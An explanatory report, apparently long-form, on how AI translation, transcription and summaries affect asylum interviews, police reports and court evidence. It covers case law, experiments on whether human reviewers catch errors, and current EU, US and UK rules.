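The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify the other side in advance, so a defendant would at least learn that software had produced it.

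Furman's examples are facial recognition and a program that compares works of art, but the rule would probably also cover a machine translation if a human translator would have to testify as an expert to present it. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and what records it keeps and deletes. Both points would help the Dari speaker. For example, a good score on written health advice is weak evidence that an app correctly translated what a frightened man said in a noisy border post.

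The rule is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it, and the revised draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the wider effort to write AI rules.

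### Asylum cases have fewer barriers

These protections would do little for most asylum applicants. The Confrontation Clause applies only to criminal prosecutions, and the Federal Rules of Evidence don't bind immigration judges. The border officer's notes can go into the Dari speaker's file without anyone asking whether the app was a conduit. He can argue that the notes deserve little weight, as Serra successfully did after an interpreter translated his word for colic as "colleagues", but the judge can still compare them with his testimony.

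British immigration tribunals can also admit evidence that an ordinary civil court would exclude, so disputes there are usually about how much weight the evidence deserves. One example is *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which the First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. This is the case Lee describes, involving a letter translated with ChatGPT. A witness known as YR wrote the letter to support an Egyptian political activist. It said that the man belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood and was "considered one of the distinguished members" (the letter misspelled "distinguished").

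YR first told the judge that his daughter had translated the letter. The letter ended with a stray chatbot sentence offering to adapt the text into "a formal affidavit format". When the judge asked about it, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT, and that his daughter had compared the two versions. The judge found it unfortunate that the tribunal had noticed the sentence before the appellant's solicitors did.

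The opposing representative, Mr Lack, did not challenge the letter's weight on this ground, because a person had been involved in the translation. He argued instead that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his activities. A translation can cause this kind of discrepancy. If YR's Arabic meant "well known" or "respected", then "distinguished" overstated the appellant's importance. The daughter's check makes such an error less likely, but ruling it out requires comparing the Arabic with the English.

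To make the same kind of comparison, the Dari speaker needs a record of his original speech. A recording would be best, because the app's Dari transcript may already lack the negation. If the officer saved neither, the evidence disappeared when the conversation ended, just as the Kansas trooper's typed questions did.

### Signatures and silence

Suppose the officer reads the notes back through the app, and the man signs them. Under the federal evidence rules, a statement counts as a party's own if he has shown that he adopted it or believed it to be true. American asylum regulations go further by presuming that an applicant who signs the application form knows what it says. But a man who can't read English can vouch only for what he heard in Dari, and the app may have made a different mistake when it translated the notes back.

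People may also confirm an interpreter's work without signing anything, by saying that they understand the interpreter. A representative can remind them of this statement later, as in the appeal that Kamil observed, but it is not evidence that the interpreter's English was accurate.

Even a speaker who complains about the interpreting may be held to an answer that the complaint leaves out. The Upper Tribunal's *TS (interpreters) Eritrea* (2019) quotes at length from *Perera*, a 2004 Court of Appeal case about a Sinhalese speaker whose solicitor had made a fairly detailed written complaint about the interpreter at his asylum interview. The complaint did not mention his supposed answer that the JVP, a Sri Lankan party, never used violence. The Court of Appeal held that the adjudicator could rely on that answer, partly because nobody had complained about it.

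This gives lawyers a good reason to check the whole record and list every error they find. But a complaint that lists six mistakes can make a seventh, unlisted one look like an accurate translation. Lawyers are safest if they say that the list may be incomplete and ask for an independent check of the whole recording.

At this stage the Dari speaker needs a dated correction that quotes the wrong sentence and states what he said. He also needs a note of who read the record back, in what language and with which app. He can make a correction at any time, but it loses much of its value once an official has pointed out the contradiction, because it then looks like an excuse. By then, nobody may remember whether the officer read him that sentence.

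### Proving that the error mattered

A speaker who can prove a mistranslation may still lose if it didn't affect the outcome. According to the Upper Tribunal, an appeal over poor interpreting at a hearing is unlikely to succeed if nothing suggests that the interpreting harmed the appellant's case. That will be so if the judge had reasons for disbelieving the appellant that didn't depend on the oral evidence.

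In *Perera*, the appellant's lawyer argued that nobody can know what an adjudicator would have decided without a particular misunderstanding. The court was not persuaded. It found no "real possibility" that the conclusions might have been different, because the adjudicator had given other good reasons for them, including inconsistencies between the appellant's written statements and his interview about a raid on a house.

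Some such test is necessary because, as another judge in the case observed, translation is bound to be inexact at times, and tribunals could finish few interpreted cases if every slip required a new hearing. But a weakness in the court's reasoning is that it uses the written evidence to show that bad interpreting at the hearing did no harm, even though an earlier interpreter may have introduced errors into that evidence. Perera's lawyers had not explained the inconsistencies, so the court had no specific translation error to consider. An appellant with the original recordings might be able to identify one.

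The effect of an error also depends on how many other discrepancies the judge relied on. In the earlier illustration, three independent discrepancies raised the odds of fabrication from even to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the Dari speaker proves that the app caused one of them, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or still 80%. An appeal judge could reasonably conclude that the error made no difference.

That conclusion is wrong if the same app also translated the other two statements. Proof that it dropped one negation is a reason to doubt the rest of its output, so the judge should not just discard that discrepancy and give the others full weight. The speaker's lawyer should ask an expert to check every passage the judge might rely on, even if the man has complained about only one.

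The lawyer needs a Dari linguist, the recording and enough time before the hearing to do this. The judge's written reasons will show which discrepancies mattered, but they arrive only after the decision. In the United States that is often too late, because the Board of Immigration Appeals refuses to consider new explanations.

A similar problem arose in a criminal case, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Romo-Chavez* (2012), in which one officer had translated a border interview for another. Romo-Chavez blamed the translation for apparent inconsistencies in his story, but the jury convicted him on all counts. On appeal, the government argued that the translating officer had been only a conduit, so the translated statements were Romo-Chavez's own.

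### When will an appeal tribunal revisit the interpreting?

The appellant in *TS* said she was a Pentecostal Christian from Eritrea. At her hearing in September 2018, she gave evidence through the tribunal's Amharic interpreter. Her solicitors had brought a second interpreter, Mr Beyene, to check the translation. During cross-examination, he told her barrister in a note that the appellant and the tribunal's interpreter did not understand each other correctly.

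The barrister asked for a new hearing, and then for a break to go through the questions and answers with her client. The judge refused. He described the concerns as "vague and non-specific", and he suspected "a whiff of tactics". He also said he could not referee between two interpreters. The woman, who knew some English, had told him herself that the interpreter was not translating her answers accurately, but he did not address this in his decision. He found her not credible, largely because of inconsistencies in her written statements and interview record.

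The barrister said in a statement that the tribunal's interpreter approached her at a bus stop after the hearing. The interpreter told her that the client had been lying, that Eritrea was safe and that she felt sorry for the judge. The barrister sent her statement to the tribunal within days, but it apparently never reached the judge.

The Upper Tribunal ordered a fresh hearing with a different judge and interpreter. It called the argument about the translation "finely balanced" and would probably have rejected it without the conversation at the bus stop. The woman won because the interpreter had revealed a bias, so her lawyers did not have to show which sentences were wrong. Someone challenging a software translation will not have that kind of evidence.

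In the decision, the Upper Tribunal advises appeal tribunals to be slow to overturn a judge's ruling because of interpreting problems, and to give weight to the judge's view of whether the interpreter and the speaker understood each other. Judges should normally check this at the start of the hearing with a few questions, such as how the person travelled there. The Upper Tribunal expects an experienced judge to notice vague or unexpected replies, or a suspiciously short translation of a long answer.

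Those signs can reveal that two people don't share a dialect, but they would not reveal the Dari speaker's problem. "I saw my brother" is a clear answer of the right length to a question about his brother. A judge who doesn't know Dari has no reason to notice anything wrong, so an appeal tribunal has little reason to defer to the judge's impression on this kind of error. It has more reason to defer on complaints about general confusion, because the judge, unlike the tribunal, was in the room.

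Lawyers must also raise a problem during the hearing, which usually requires someone there who knows both languages. In an earlier case, *SJ (Iran)*, an interpreter responded to criticism by lowering her voice until others couldn't hear her translation. The tribunal sent the appeal back for a new hearing. A translation app that speaks only through the witness's headphones would make checking just as hard.

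Federal appeals courts in the United States defer even more to the original decision. They must accept the immigration authorities' findings of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to disagree, and they can consider only the evidence already in the file. If the Dari speaker gets a linguist's report after the Board has ruled, the court can't consider it. He can ask the Board to reopen the case, but he normally needs evidence that he could not have presented earlier. If he had the recording all along, the government can argue that he should have had it checked before the hearing.

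### Asylum referrals without an interview

Since 28 July 2026, some asylum applicants in the United States may have no asylum interview in which to catch mistakes in their written application. Before then, people who applied when they weren't already facing deportation in court normally had an interview with an asylum officer. A rule from USCIS (2026), the agency that employs those officers, lets them refer some of these applications to an immigration judge based on the written record alone. The agency still interviews applicants before it grants or denies asylum itself.

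USCIS estimates that officers may refer about 132,000 new applicants a year without an interview because a legal bar applies or they do not merit asylum as a matter of discretion. Up to 444,724 pending cases, or 31% of the backlog, could also be affected. These figures exclude applicants whom an officer considers ineligible on the merits, and the agency has no estimate for that group. Those applicants are the most vulnerable to mistranslation, because the officer has to judge their story from the English text.

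A mistranslation can also create a legal bar. Applicants generally have to apply within a year of arriving. Suppose an Afghan woman arrived in early 2025 and applied that December. If a program converts the Afghan year wrongly and dates her arrival to early 2024, her application will appear almost a year late. An officer who interviewed her could ask about the date or look at her original documents. Without an interview, the mistake may go unnoticed unless an official entry record shows the correct date.

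USCIS argues that interviews in such cases duplicate work that an immigration judge will do later. It acknowledges that officers may refer some people who would have received asylum after an interview, but expects this to be rare, partly because officers can still choose to interview. Faster referral could also let people testify while their memories are fresher. Skipping the interview also leaves the judge with one fewer interpreted account to compare with the applicant's testimony.

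These advantages depend on her getting a hearing. IPTP (2026), a project that tracks American immigration policy, points to one of the rule's footnotes, which covers recent changes that let immigration judges reject some asylum cases early. According to the footnote, an applicant who had no interview may also lose in immigration court "without a hearing". In that case, no official would have asked her about her form. Four legal services organisations sued on 19 August to challenge the rule.

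The rule also ends the requirement that a referral letter include an assessment of the applicant's credibility. USCIS says this saves time where credibility was not the reason for the referral. But an applicant could learn from the assessment that an officer had seen a contradiction, giving her lawyer time to look for a translation error before the hearing.

An applicant who uses an app to translate her application into English should therefore keep her original text and record the app's name and the date she used it. The government receives only the English version, and the app may translate the same text differently by the time a judge asks about it.

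## Do people catch the errors when they check?

Agencies that use AI intermediaries usually answer worries about errors by promising that a person checks the output. The Home Office relies on its caseworkers to do this, and Axon on the officer who signs the report. Reviewers can miss an error because they don't look closely enough, or because the text gives no sign of it even on a close reading. Most of the evidence on how well people check comes from experiments rather than real cases.

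### Reading a false report

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an inaccurate report can still affect someone who already knows the facts, as an officer reviewing an AI draft does. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was accurate for some and contained misinformation for others. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

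The misinformation significantly impaired people's memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they strongly identified with the police, as many officers presumably do. But an officer who was at the scene may remember it better than someone who read a summary.

The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage. The preprint *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* calls these "largely effective". A conference abstract from May 2026, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, calls the protection "partial". Both descriptions would fit if the safeguards removed most, but not all, of the effect. The remaining effect could still harm a suspect if it involves a sentence that is crucial to his case.

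Memories of footage can change too. In *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. False reports could make people remember things that the footage didn't show, according to Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage, witnesses can be misled*. A reviewer is therefore probably safer replaying the footage when checking each disputed sentence than relying on memory of a single viewing.

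### Do warnings help?

Adding a warning about AI errors to a text takes much less work than checking it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in two experiments with 1,223 American adults, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Most participants read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements on the subject. The article influenced people about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

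In the first experiment, ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no effect on the article's influence. A longer warning, which explained why AI systems produce biased or invented claims, lowered people's trust in AI generally but didn't significantly reduce the influence of this article.

In the second experiment, some people afterwards read a correction with a summary of criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. This reduced the article's influence modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36). The correction was not significantly better than the longer warning in a direct comparison. Only people who received both ended up with views that the researchers couldn't distinguish from those of people who had never read the article.

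Opinions about tax policy are very different from testimony, so the size of these effects may not be the same for testimony. But the likely explanation still applies, which is that someone who knows that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know which sentence is wrong. If an asylum seeker's statement carries a notice that software translated it, the notice gives the official no reason to doubt the word "we" in particular. A correction that quotes the sentence gives the official that reason, though the official may not entirely forget the original version.

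### A wrong transcript changes what listeners hear

A reviewer who has the audio can check the transcript against it, but the Australian linguist Helen Fraser has found that reading a transcript can change what people hear, an effect called priming.

In *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there* (Fraser, 2018), 76 native English speakers listened to one minute of an indistinct recording from a real murder trial and wrote down what they heard. Fraser had made up the phrase "Adelaide bank account" because some of the syllables vaguely suggested it. One listener wrote the full phrase, and 19 others wrote just "bank account". Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners to find the full phrase in the recording. All 37 said they could, and 25 were definite.

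The suggestion also changed how listeners transcribed other parts of the recording. Before hearing it, 3% had written "bank" in an earlier passage. Afterwards, 37% of those who transcribed the recording again wrote "bank" there, apparently because they now thought the conversation was about banking.

Fraser also tested a phrase from the police transcript, "At the start we made a pact", which had played a crucial role in the murder conviction. Earlier research had found the phrase inaccurate. Nobody heard it unprompted, but about three in ten of the people asked to listen for it said they heard it in the relevant passage.

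*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) uses an emergency call from New Zealand. The caller, David Bain, had found his family dead, and a court later convicted him of murdering them. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in a few seconds of heavy breathing. Experts for both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, and the judges kept the passage from the jury, which acquitted Bain.

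None of the 50 students in the experiment heard the phrase at first, but about half accepted it once the researchers suggested it. This happened even when the students had first been given a more plausible suggestion, "I can't breathe", which most accepted. The Conversation's *Covert recordings as evidence in court* reports that in an earlier experiment with the same call, many people kept hearing the officer's version after learning that experts on both sides had rejected it.

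These recordings were very poor, so priming probably has less effect with a clear recording of an asylum interview, but it could be a serious problem with body-camera audio from a noisy street. Speech recognition also tends to make errors that a primed listener would accept. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley ran a version of Whisper on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors replaced one word with another. Of these replacements, 32.4% changed the meaning but made sense in context.

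Together, these figures imply about two such errors in every hundred words. Most of the wrong words also sounded fairly similar to the right ones. Harrington and colleagues expect these errors to be the hardest for human checkers to spot, but they didn't test any checkers.

A reviewer can reduce the effect of priming by writing down an important passage from the audio before reading the transcript. Correcting the transcript directly is faster, but it exposes the reviewer to every plausible mistake first.

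### How "we" survives back-translation

Suppose a woman says in Dari, *ba bāzār raftam*, "I went to the market". The speech recognition software writes *raftim* ("we went") instead of *raftam*, and the translation program accurately translates the transcript as "We went to the market." To check the English, an official has the program translate it back into Dari. The result, *ba bāzār raftim*, matches the transcript, so the translation passes the check.

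Now suppose the transcript is right and the translation program wrongly wrote "we". The back-translation is again *ba bāzār raftim*. This time it doesn't match the transcript, but an official who reads only English can't see the difference, as a Dari reader could. If he has the back-translation translated into English, he gets "We went to the market", which matches the sentence he was trying to check.

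Back-translation can also hide an error in the first translation, as Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. If a Mandarin speaker leaves out the subject and the program wrongly supplies "we", it may leave the subject out again when it translates the English back into Mandarin. The two Mandarin sentences then match, and the wrong pronoun appears only in the English.

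The table shows which checks could reveal that the woman said "I".

| Check | If the transcript is wrong | If only the translation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, compared by a Dari reader | No | Yes |
| Back-translation, compared by an English reader | No | No |
| Second model with the Dari transcript | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Second model with the recording | Possibly | Possibly |
| Accurate read-back to the speaker | Yes, if she notices | Yes, if she notices |
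| Bilingual reviewer with the recording | Yes, if the audio is clear | Yes |

Back-translation works better for people who can read the original. Mehandru and colleagues tested it with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors read 28 sentences from real discharge instructions and decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations. The translation of one sentence, about two antibiotics, was dangerously wrong. Of the doctors who saw a back-translation, 94% rejected it, compared with 53% of those who saw an automatic quality rating. But when the researchers took the doctors' confidence into account, only the quality rating significantly improved decisions overall.

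Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, gave a similar task to 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information, half of which needed correction. People who saw back-translations were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate group, at 77%, saw a table of questions, such as who should wear a mask, with answers from both the original and the back-translation. Most groups were worse at spotting bad translations than at recognising good ones.

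Like the doctors, an asylum official knows what he means when he asks a question, so back-translation could show him that "Where did they hold you?" had become "Where did they hit you?" Only the applicant knows what she meant by her answers. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit people who read only the translated language.

### Confidence scores and second models

Some programs attach a confidence score to their output. An agency can also check translations with separate software such as COMET-QE, which produced the quality ratings in the study with doctors. Human experts judged that nine of the translations in that study posed at least a moderate risk to patients. COMET-QE gave two of the nine its best rating, which indicates that the meaning is consistent with the original, and gave only two its worst.

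An average score can also hide one doubtful word. If a program assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 199 words and 0.40 to "not", the average for the passage is still 0.987. Scores for each word would draw attention to "not", but they give the reviewer no warning when the program assigns high confidence to an error such as *raftim*.

Highlighting suspected errors did not significantly help the people in Ki's study, perhaps because the highlights were on Spanish text they couldn't read. Explanations from a language model helped somewhat, but in 13% of cases people changed a correct decision to a wrong one after reading them, compared with 7% for back-translation. People rated the explanations and back-translation as equally useful, so an agency can't rely on staff preferences to choose a checking tool.

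A second model can find some of the first one's errors, though both may fail on the same sentences, as Wu and colleagues' tests suggested. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), people reviewed test questions that software had translated from English into South Asian languages. Reviewers changed 54.8% of the translations that still failed automated checks after automated correction. The remaining problems included mistranslations and missing content. Reviewers edited 82% of the Punjabi items they reviewed but only 35% of the Odia ones, so a check that works in one language may be much less useful in another.

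These were the hardest cases, not a sample of ordinary translations, but they suggest that a second model is more useful for showing a person where to look than for certifying that a text is right. If two speech recognition programs produce *raftam* and *raftim* from the same recording, a Dari speaker can replay that word, but if both mistakenly produce *raftim*, there is no disagreement to prompt a check.

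### What the speaker and a bilingual reviewer can add

Read-back lets the woman hear "we went to the market" in Dari and object that she went alone. It can fail if the same interpreter reads the record back. An interpreter who remembers that she said "I" may say "I" again without noticing that the English has "we", and the woman then confirms a sentence that isn't in the record.

The same interpreter or model can also repeat a mistake in reverse when it translates a statement back for the speaker to check. If it turned the Tamil month Avani into "August", it may turn "August" back into "Avani". The speaker hears the word he used and agrees, and the date in the record remains wrong. A different interpreter or model may expose the problem by choosing another word.

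When a sentence is ambiguous, a reviewer cannot tell from it what the speaker meant, but the speaker knows. However, she may be too exhausted to check carefully, or may not realise that one pronoun could matter. An official who is told about an error may also refuse to correct it. Määttä found a case in which an officer let the record say there had been a threat where it should have said there had been a killing.

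A bilingual reviewer with the recording can check both the transcript and the translation. No other check lets someone besides the speaker compare her words with the English at every stage. It still depends on the reviewer's judgement. The five bilingual people who assessed translations for Ki and colleagues agreed only moderately on which were safe to share (a kappa of 0.449, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A reviewer also needs to know the speaker's dialect and have time to listen.

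### Do reviewers trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes between accepting wrong information and failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. A caseworker might wrongly accept that the woman went to the market with others, or might not notice that a summary left out her reason for going.

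*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used paid online participants, who had little stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave specialists a task from their own work found much weaker evidence or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

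Laboratory results may exaggerate how readily asylum caseworkers and police officers defer to software, because these reviewers are doing their own jobs. Real reviewers do catch errors. Home Office specialists, who had transcripts for comparison, failed more than a fifth of the summaries they checked. But the police supervisors who rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate still approved them about as often as other reports.

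Sometimes nobody may be checking. The Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records a House of Lords hearing on how English and Welsh police transcribe interviews. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, described a force where typists sent their transcripts to officers for checking, but the officers thought they couldn't change them because the typists had formally certified them as accurate. Haworth said there was "a real possibility" that nobody was checking.

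Defence lawyers are supposed to provide another check, but Haworth recalled only one occasion, about 20 years ago, when she had the chance to listen to a recording. The interview lasted 45 minutes, but the trial was starting in 30 minutes and she also had to read the file. She thinks most lawyers still assume that somebody has checked the transcript.

Human typists produced these transcripts, and software would be used in the same process. Mistakes in them can harm a suspect's case because English courts may hold it against him if he later relies on something he failed to mention in his police interview. "Maybe you failed to mention something, but maybe it was summarised out," Haworth told the committee.

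A reviewer may also want the AI to change the account. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe a police officer who uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot. The officer asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, one that would make a judge weep, and said the aim was the highest sentence. Given those instructions, the officer's own review would have offered little protection. The prosecution relied on the statement at the sentencing hearing, and the Court of Appeal condemned the practice in September 2026.

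## What do current rules require of AI translation and summaries?

Reviewers often miss plausible errors, so a speaker also needs to know that software handled the account, have access to the original speech and be able to correct the record. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or Britain guarantees all three. The most detailed, the EU's AI Act, exempts much of the translation and summarising that asylum offices do.

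### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts strict duties on the uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, including some in asylum, policing and the courts. The asylum uses include helping an authority examine an application or assess the reliability of the evidence. Authorities may still use high-risk systems, but the systems must be suitably accurate, keep logs and allow human oversight. An agency that uses one to help decide someone's case must also tell that person.

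These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the same date for systems used in migration, asylum and border control.

The Act's separate transparency duties did begin in August. Piñeiro (2026) explains in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that they should help people recognise when they are interacting with AI. The duties might help an applicant who speaks to an official through a translation app, but they are unlikely to help one whose interview transcript is summarised by AI, because that applicant never interacts with the software.

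### Why translation and summaries escape it

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Developers decide whether their own system qualifies, though a system that profiles people never does. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work.

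The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exempt from high-risk classification systems that transcribe asylum interviews, translate the transcripts or produce neutral summaries for the file. A system loses the exemption if it adds elements that the applicant's statements don't contain, assesses credibility, or links the statements to the legal test for asylum.

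Preparatory work is exempt because its output is supposed to have very little effect on the assessment that follows. That is plausible for software that sorts documents into folders, but much less so for translation, since a single wrong pronoun can make an applicant seem to contradict herself. The guidelines tell developers to interpret the exemption narrowly. But they also rule out any separate assessment of risk once a system meets one of the conditions for exemption, so proof that a program often mistranslates Tigrinya might not be enough to make it high-risk.

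The guidelines also don't explain whether a summariser keeps its exemption if it sometimes invents facts. The classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do, and no developer intends that. The guidelines don't mention omissions in this context, although a summary can leave out an applicant's reason for not disclosing an assault and still look neutral.

The guidelines are stricter about software that looks for discrepancies. A program may highlight word-for-word differences between two statements and remain exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it labels those differences as credibility concerns. The software the German government plans to use to help officials check contradictory statements would therefore probably be high-risk.

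Suppose an asylum office translates two statements by machine, and a second program flags "I" in one and "we" in the other as a credibility problem. The guidelines treat connected systems as a whole if their joint output influences a decision, so the translation program would lose its exemption too. If an official instead compares the translations and reaches the same conclusion, the translation program stays exempt, and the applicant faces the same error without the Act's protection.

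The high-risk category includes systems that help an authority examine complaints about its asylum decisions, and the Commission counts complaints about interpretation among these. A program that helps assess whether an interview was badly translated would therefore normally be high-risk, even though the program that did the translation would be exempt.

For police work, the draft excludes translation and transcription from the category of evaluating evidence, but includes systems that assess a witness's credibility by the internal consistency of her statements. Speech recognition in court is also not classed as high-risk, even though the Commission acknowledges that a transcript may become evidence and that its errors may affect fundamental rights. That could change if the software also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments for a judge. A lawyer's own translation software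 falls outside the court category because the lawyer isn't acting for the court.

The guidelines are not final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be legally binding, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

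### Interpreting in European criminal cases

An older EU law, Directive 2010/64, gives suspects in criminal proceedings a right to interpretation and to translation of essential documents. Whether a person or a machine does the work, the quality must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and suspects must be able to complain if it isn't. The directive does not cover asylum interviews.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this requires in its 2021 ruling in *IS* (C-564/19). Hungarian police had questioned a Swedish citizen of Turkish origin through a Swedish interpreter about a suspected firearms offence. Nothing in the file showed how they had chosen the interpreter or checked his or her skills, or whether the interpreter and the suspect understood each other. The court held that member states must take specific steps to ensure that interpreting is adequate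 and that judges can review it. It also held that a court may not convict someone in his absence if poor interpreting left him uninformed of the accusation, or if nobody can establish how good the interpreting was.

This puts the risk of unverifiable interpreting on the state. An asylum applicant, by contrast, usually bears the consequences herself if nobody can check the translation. The ruling concerns only whether the accused understood the accusation, and does not decide how a court should treat a discrepancy in his translated answers. But a defence lawyer could reasonably argue that police who use an app must be able to show how well it works in the suspect's language.

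Under the EU's new procedural rules for asylum cases, the audio recording settles any doubt about the written record. The recording can reveal a translation error, whether or not AI was involved, but only if someone suspects the error first.

### How American agencies classify ICE's translator

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Federal agencies follow instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which set extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

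Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train staff, and provide fail-safes and a consistent appeal process. OMB told them to stop using any system that did not comply by 3 April 2026. Pilot projects limited in scale and duration are largely exempt.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a real-time translation service for staff who speak with people who know little English. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that the department at first decided the tool did not affect people's rights. This seems to have been partly because staff would not rely on the tool alone for material vital to someone's rights or benefits. The article objects that officers would probably use it to explain rights, instructions and deadlines, and a person who misses a deadline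 can lose those rights.

The department later changed its position. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 inventory, a public list of the department's AI systems, describes the service as a high-impact tool developed with Microsoft Azure. The July inventory gives a start date of June 2025, although the January inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the safeguards, but pointed out that ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public list disclosed it.

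Anyone ICE interviewed in autumn 2025 therefore could not have learned from the inventory that the tool was in use. Even an accurate inventory doesn't show whether an officer used the tool in a particular interview. To find that out, the speaker's lawyer would need a note in the file, and preferably the recording and the software's output.

The phrase "a principal basis" also leaves agencies a lot of freedom. Just Security argues that it should cover any important factor in a decision, but that the department often treats a system as harmless if a person reviews its output. The department did this with ICE tools that translate and extract information from emails and mobile phones, but an officer who can't read the original messages can review only the translation.

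In January 2026 the department listed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact. It had exempted another 46 that were presumed high-impact under OMB's rules, usually because it considered them only supporting tools. An agency could make the same argument about a translated interview, since an officer also considers other evidence. The department does not always accept that argument, as ICE's translator shows, but the classification depends on the agency that wants to use the tool.

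### Rules for AI police reports

California and Utah have laws that specifically regulate police reports written with AI. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a report to disclose that AI wrote all or part of it and to name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software used.

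These duties let a suspect's lawyer see whether a disputed confession was already in the first draft. Under the law, an AI draft also does not count as the officer's statement unless it is the official report. The law does not similarly protect a suspect whose words the software has changed.

Utah's law, passed in 2025, is less demanding. A report must carry a notice that it contains AI-generated content, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. The law doesn't require the department to keep the first draft. A Utah lawyer may therefore know that software helped write a report but have no way to find out which sentences it wrote. Neither law gives the speaker a chance to correct the report before a prosecutor reads it.

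### Courts under pressure to use AI

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), whose advice to American state courts is not binding, recommends more checks than either police law requires. NCSC's *Navigating AI in court translation* advises courts to have certified translators and interpreters review the output regularly, put disclaimers on translated documents, let users report errors, and learn from audits. It also recommends starting with a few specific uses.

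The Superior Court in Orange County, California, which the NCSC presents as a pioneer, uses a language model to translate documents into Spanish and Vietnamese. *Court Application for Translation (CAT)* (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), a presentation by two of the court's executives to court interpreter coordinators, describes how the court extended the system from brochures to reports in child protection cases. These reports can run to more than 75 pages, and interpreters had spent hours translating them aloud.

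The court planned to pilot the system in mid-September 2025 in one courtroom, with one type of report. It instead introduced the system on 21 August for all reports in all child protection courtrooms, because of what the presentation calls an "interpreter crisis". Staff had trained the system on sample reports and checked its translations, but the pilot might have revealed problems in use.

The published test results are also of limited help for judging factual accuracy. In the first phase, which covered brochures and video scripts, the system scored 66 on BLEU for Spanish and 64 for Vietnamese, but BLEU can miss a reversed fact. A certified translator then compared Spanish translations by the language model and by Microsoft's standard translation system without knowing which was which. The language model averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Microsoft's system averaged 2.80. The scale ran from "incoherent"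 to "fluent and natural", so it measured how well the Spanish read more than whether the facts were right.

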